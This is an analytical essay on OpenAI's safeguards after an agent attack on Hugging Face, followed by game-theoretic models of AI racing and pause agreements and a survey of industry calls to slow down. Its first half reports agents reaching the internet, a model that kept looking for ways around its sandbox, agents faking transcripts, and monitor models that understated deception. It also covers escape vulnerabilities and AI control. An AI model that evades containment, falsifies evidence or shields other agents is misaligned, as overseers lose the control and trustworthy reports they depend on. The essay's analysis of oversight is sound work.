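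When training resumed in October, OpenAI trained its most advanced models without live internet access. By November it had added an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the safeguards into three stages. The company contains models during research, tests and monitors them more closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

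On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any such training continued, but called full safety cases an aspiration. It restarted training three days later.

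On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had therefore resumed with weaknesses it did not know about. It had also begun a continuing search for flaws that could let a model escape. This was a reasonable response, but by starting the search OpenAI also acknowledged that a pause of a few weeks would not find every flaw.

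### Whether OpenAI relied on its agents less

By OpenAI's own figures, its researchers relied on agents more after July, not less.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time for each day of human work | Less than one day (before June) | 3.1 days (mid-August) |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (November report) |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
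| Tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The last two rows appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which measures tasks by how long they would take a person. The heaviest users spent far more than the median. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the top bills at $23,000 a day.

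The success rates mostly show that the agents were becoming more competent. Spending is better evidence of trust because researchers chose how much work to hand over, though newer models may cost more to run and OpenAI does not pay list prices. Still, spending rose fourfold within a few months that included the second pause, which makes a lasting loss of confidence unlikely. Reliance might have grown even faster without the July attack, and no published figure rules that out.

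OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning. In the six months before the September report, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

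People could not check most of the work closely. At 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, an eight-hour day produces about 25 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent a fifth of the day reviewing it would have less than four minutes for each of those hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier even to estimate how often the agents succeeded.

OpenAI responded to this shortage of human attention by delegating the checking to AI as well. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Distrust of the agents has therefore led OpenAI to give more work to AI, although the added work is watching other AI. How well this works depends on how independent the monitors are, because a monitor that shares the flaws of the model it watches adds little protection, as in the earlier example of two models checking each other.

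### Shlegeris's prediction

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had imagined a similar situation two years earlier in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024). In his scenario, a company that depends on AI for much of its research catches a model trying to escape. Some staff are horrified. Others reply that models often do strange things, that this one may have been copying stories about rogue AI, and that the company would lose its lead to less careful rivals if it stopped.

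Shlegeris thought the second group might well win, because one incident would not convince people who already doubted that models could have dangerous aims of their own. He concluded that developers should prepare to use models safely even when they may be misaligned, an approach researchers call AI control.

OpenAI did more than this argument suggests. It slowed its training twice, deactivated the model that had done most of the damage, and barred even its own researchers from using that model. The first slowdown came before any government had imposed new rules on liability or prize-sharing, although Tan had predicted that a warning shot would change little without them.

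Shlegeris was mostly right in other respects. The deactivated model was an internal one with no customers, so losing it mattered much less than withdrawing a product would have. OpenAI kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The investigators relied mainly on Sol to read the transcripts, because they had too little time to read them all. They found that the models doing this analysis sometimes understated how deceptive the agents had been.

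The attack could also be explained without giving up on the models. If the agents were trying to get a good score, a developer can hope to fix the problem with better training rewards and stronger sandboxes, and many of OpenAI's measures took this approach. This explanation would have been harder to apply if the agents had tried to copy themselves to safety, as in Shlegeris's scenario, so the events of July did not fully test the argument.

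The incident was in some ways a harder test for OpenAI, though, because it involved hundreds of agents, harmed outside companies and became public. OpenAI's researchers still went on to use more agents, which supports the main point that discovering misbehaviour does not by itself end a company's dependence on the systems that misbehaved.

### Short pauses and lasting safeguards

| OpenAI's response | How long it lasted |
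|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | 11 days |
| Delay to Astra | A few months at most, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on public release by mid-November |
| Monitoring of all training and testing with tools | No announced end |
| No live internet access in frontier training | Still in force in November |
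| Review before a model moves to the next stage | Still in force in November |

The two pauses totaled 25 days, about a fifth of the four months between 20 July and 18 November, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. The safeguards remained in place after the pauses ended. In a separate, similar case, according to IT Brief, OpenAI halted its staff's access to a model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox, then restored access with limits after adding new tests and rebuilding part of its monitoring.

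A deployer with serious doubts may still pause only briefly. Suppose that in the running example, where deploying at once was worth 4.5, two weeks' work cuts the possible loss from 100 to 10, and monitoring reduces the gain from 10 to 8. Deployment is then worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1. If a year's delay reduces that value by 10%, two weeks' delay reduces it by less than half a percent. The deployer should therefore pause until the safeguards are ready. Waiting longer would be worthwhile only if it resolved more of the doubt or reduced the possible loss further.

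This reasoning is weakest in its estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the loss. OpenAI knows how much its monitoring costs but not how much harm it will prevent, and the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in October are a reason to keep that estimate modest. If the new safeguards cut the loss only from 100 to 70, deployment would be worth 4.1, less than with no safeguards. OpenAI would then have spent money on safeguards that led it to delegate more than it should.

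Most of this record is also OpenAI's own account of one company, and it covers less than six months. Safeguards that use a fifth of the monitored computing power will be tempting to cut if nothing goes wrong for a year or two. NASA's standards slipped in a similar way while its shuttles kept returning safely.

Liability may discourage cuts. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Most of the new measures came before the lawsuit, so it did not cause them, though fear of such a case may have contributed. If California wins, OpenAI will bear some of a loss that first fell on others. If it then responds as American shops did when they became liable for counterfeit cards, it will keep its agents and spend more on monitoring them.

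## Whether rivals can slow down together

OpenAI paused on its own, with no promise that its rivals would do the same. A company or government that distrusts its AI but fears falling behind has less to lose from slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Game theorists have worked out the conditions under which a joint slowdown could last, and in 2026 the staff and heads of AI companies began asking governments to arrange one.

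### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks. One country is certain to build AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has a better chance. If either accelerates, both bear a shared penalty, whichever wins. The penalty covers loss of control of the AI, misuse, and conflict between great powers.

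Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. Before subtracting the shared cost, each country expects 60 if both go at the same pace. If one accelerates alone, it expects 80 and the other expects 40. The tables show the payoffs after subtracting the shared cost, with country A's first in each cell.

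| Shared cost of 10 | B keeps the normal pace | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the normal pace | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| A accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

| Shared cost of 40 | B keeps the normal pace | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the normal pace | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| A accelerates | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get by keeping the normal pace. When the shared cost is 40, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other's pace. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the shared cost exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is 20 here. That gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the slower country's chance of being first and *A* and *B* are the values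 of coming first and second.

Distrust of AI can therefore make restraint possible. If each country would lose 200 in a disaster, a 5% chance of one gives the first table and a 20% chance gives the second. But restraint still depends on trust in the rival. In the second table, a country should keep the normal pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If the shared loss were 200, anything above 10% would be enough.

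Tan concluded that the size of a shared loss makes no difference to a race. That is also true here when B accelerates (the right-hand columns), because A gains 20 by accelerating in both tables. Those columns match Tan's assumption that the race is already under way. Abraham and colleagues start earlier, when both countries can still choose.

The United States and China are already spending heavily on AI, which favours Tan's starting point. But a country that has begun to race can still slow down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) finds that shared risks that build up on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

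Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round, with some chance each time that AGI arrives. If one country cheats, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. Suppose the shared cost is 10, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and countries earn no profits before it arrives. A country that cheats has a 10% chance that AGI arrives before its rival responds, which is worth 70 to it, and a 90% chance of ending up in an open race worth 50. Cheating is therefore worth 52 on average, less than the 60 from keeping the bargain. Cheating is the better choice only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive in the next round, so restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI seems closest.

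The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that both governments agree about the danger. If they disagree, the less worried government determines how fast both go. For example, if A thinks the shared loss is 40 but B thinks it is 10, B will accelerate whatever A does, and A, expecting this, should accelerate too. The second assumption is that a second country adds nothing to the danger by accelerating. If its acceleration added more than 20 to the expected loss in the second table, each country should hold back even if its rival accelerated.

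### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interests. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which removes the danger but slows it down. If two equally capable states both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The cost of catastrophe is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. The paper's formulas then give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

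| | A joint pause is stable if catastrophe costs more than | A state should pause even if its rival races if catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each should pause even without an agreement. A catastrophe only about twice as bad could therefore support a joint pause. Any government that took human extinction seriously would presumably consider it worse than that.

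A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states went at the same pace. By racing while the leader pauses, the trailing state raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it will join a pause only if it puts the harm from a catastrophe above 3.6. The leader should pause even if its rival races once that harm exceeds about 1.4. If both put the harm at 2, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Stafford and colleagues also found that a state desperate to catch up will gamble.

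A stable moratorium therefore needs governments that greatly fear losing control, and it is easier to reach if the rivals are close and the winner's advantage is small. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what governments would give up. Setting up an institute requires a far smaller sacrifice than halting development, and President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in early 2025. The assumption that a pause removes all the danger is also optimistic, since OpenAI restarted training after its September pause with flaws that outsiders found within weeks.

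### Doubts about the rival and doubts about the model

In both models, each side knows how strong the other is. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when neither side knows this. States in their model can trade safety for performance, like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the state that performs better does not always win. Its chance of winning depends on how decisive a small lead is. Their formula gives the amount a state gains by cutting its safety by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, if its rival does not respond.

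| Chance of winning before and after the cut | Small leads matter little | Small leads are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The states are level | 50% → 60% | 50% → 88% |
| The state is behind by 0.5 | 27% → 35% | 1% → 5% |

If small leads are decisive, a state gains far more by cutting safety when it is level with its rival than when it is far behind. Information about a rival's capability can therefore calm a lopsided race and intensify a close one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing this information makes a race safer on balance unless small leads are highly decisive. They cite the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because the Americans did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

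In these models, the less a country expects its rival to hold back, the more reason it has to race. Doubt about its own AI usually makes racing less attractive by raising the expected harm.

Resolving that doubt can nevertheless break an agreement to hold back. Suppose the shared cost in the RAND example is equally likely to be 10 or 70. The average is 40, so joint restraint is stable and gives each country 60. If tests showed that the cost was 10, the prisoner's dilemma would return and each country would get 50. If they showed that it was 70, each would still get 60. Testing would therefore lower each country's average payoff from 60 to 55.

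The tests would help if the loss from accelerating were equally likely to be 5 or 25. Without them, both countries would act on the average of 15, accelerate and receive a payoff of 45. If they had the tests, they would still accelerate when the loss was 5 but could agree to hold back when it was 25, which would raise the average payoff to 57.5. Better testing therefore makes joint restraint more likely among countries that would otherwise race, but it can weaken restraint among countries that hold back only because they are unsure.

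### What the companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they wanted mechanisms to use later, not an immediate slowdown. They reasoned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

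Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits a coordination game equally well. In both, each side prefers joint restraint to an open race, so a company could sincerely support an agreement either way. The games differ in whether a company would still want to cheat once its rivals had slowed down, and a public statement cannot show that.

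The US government had already shown that it could make its own companies slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. But nothing required foreign rivals to slow down in return.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI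 agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that these companies rarely agree on anything.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, replied that AI companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Any single company can slow down without permission, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training. But a company that slows down alone may lose ground, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

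Amodei followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

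The other companies' leaders supported common limits, but their statements were less specific than Amodei's and did not commit any company to his waiting period. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new step. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

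Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. He said the costs would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. A law limited to the most advanced models would answer much of Sacks's objection but would not address the risks from small models.

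Anthropic was winning the race, which is another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader gains if its rivals have to slow down before they catch up. But in the moratorium model a leader also has the most reason to pause out of fear of catastrophe, so Anthropic's position does not show which motive is stronger.

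Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how much competition limits a company that wants to slow down. It adopted a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its CEO, Amodei, recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Amodei says Anthropic's wait may get longer. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

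Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the new law. That would preserve the private losses that Tan's liability remedy relies on, but it would not provide the prize-sharing that Tan also recommends.

### Checking that others have slowed down

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

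| Measure | Whom it binds | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody; it is a request | Nothing yet, because the letter asks for the tools to do the checking |
| Safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September | Nobody in law; it is voluntary | Whether companies follow their own safety rules |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice | Which models its researchers and agents use |
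| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait and power to block training | Nobody unless Congress passes a law | The same at every leading company, and whether any has started an undeclared training run |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Nobody; it is a proposal | Large computing centres in every country able to build it |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons | Governments, but only to negotiate | Whether a weapon chose its target without a person's approval |

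A company could break a waiting period without releasing anything, so outsiders would have little evidence of it. Amodei proposes giving evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators could examine records of which model did which work, but the fake transcripts in the OpenAI investigation show that agents can falsify evidence. An untrustworthy model could also help build its successor during the wait without its developer's knowledge.

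No such arrangement exists between the United States and China. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either government whether the other was secretly speeding up.

Abraham and colleagues stress that countries can punish cheating only if they can detect it. In the repeated game described earlier, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country gains by cheating if it stays undetected for seven rounds. If the chance is 30%, two rounds are enough. Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as AGI came closer. It might also be better for them to report only whether a rival had kept the rules, since Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that news of its capabilities could intensify a close race.

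Rules on autonomous weapons would be even harder to verify. An inspector who examined a Patriot battery in peacetime could not tell whether its crew would run it in automatic mode in a war. Inspectors could find out afterwards from records of each engagement, but armed forces would be reluctant to show an enemy how their weapons select targets.
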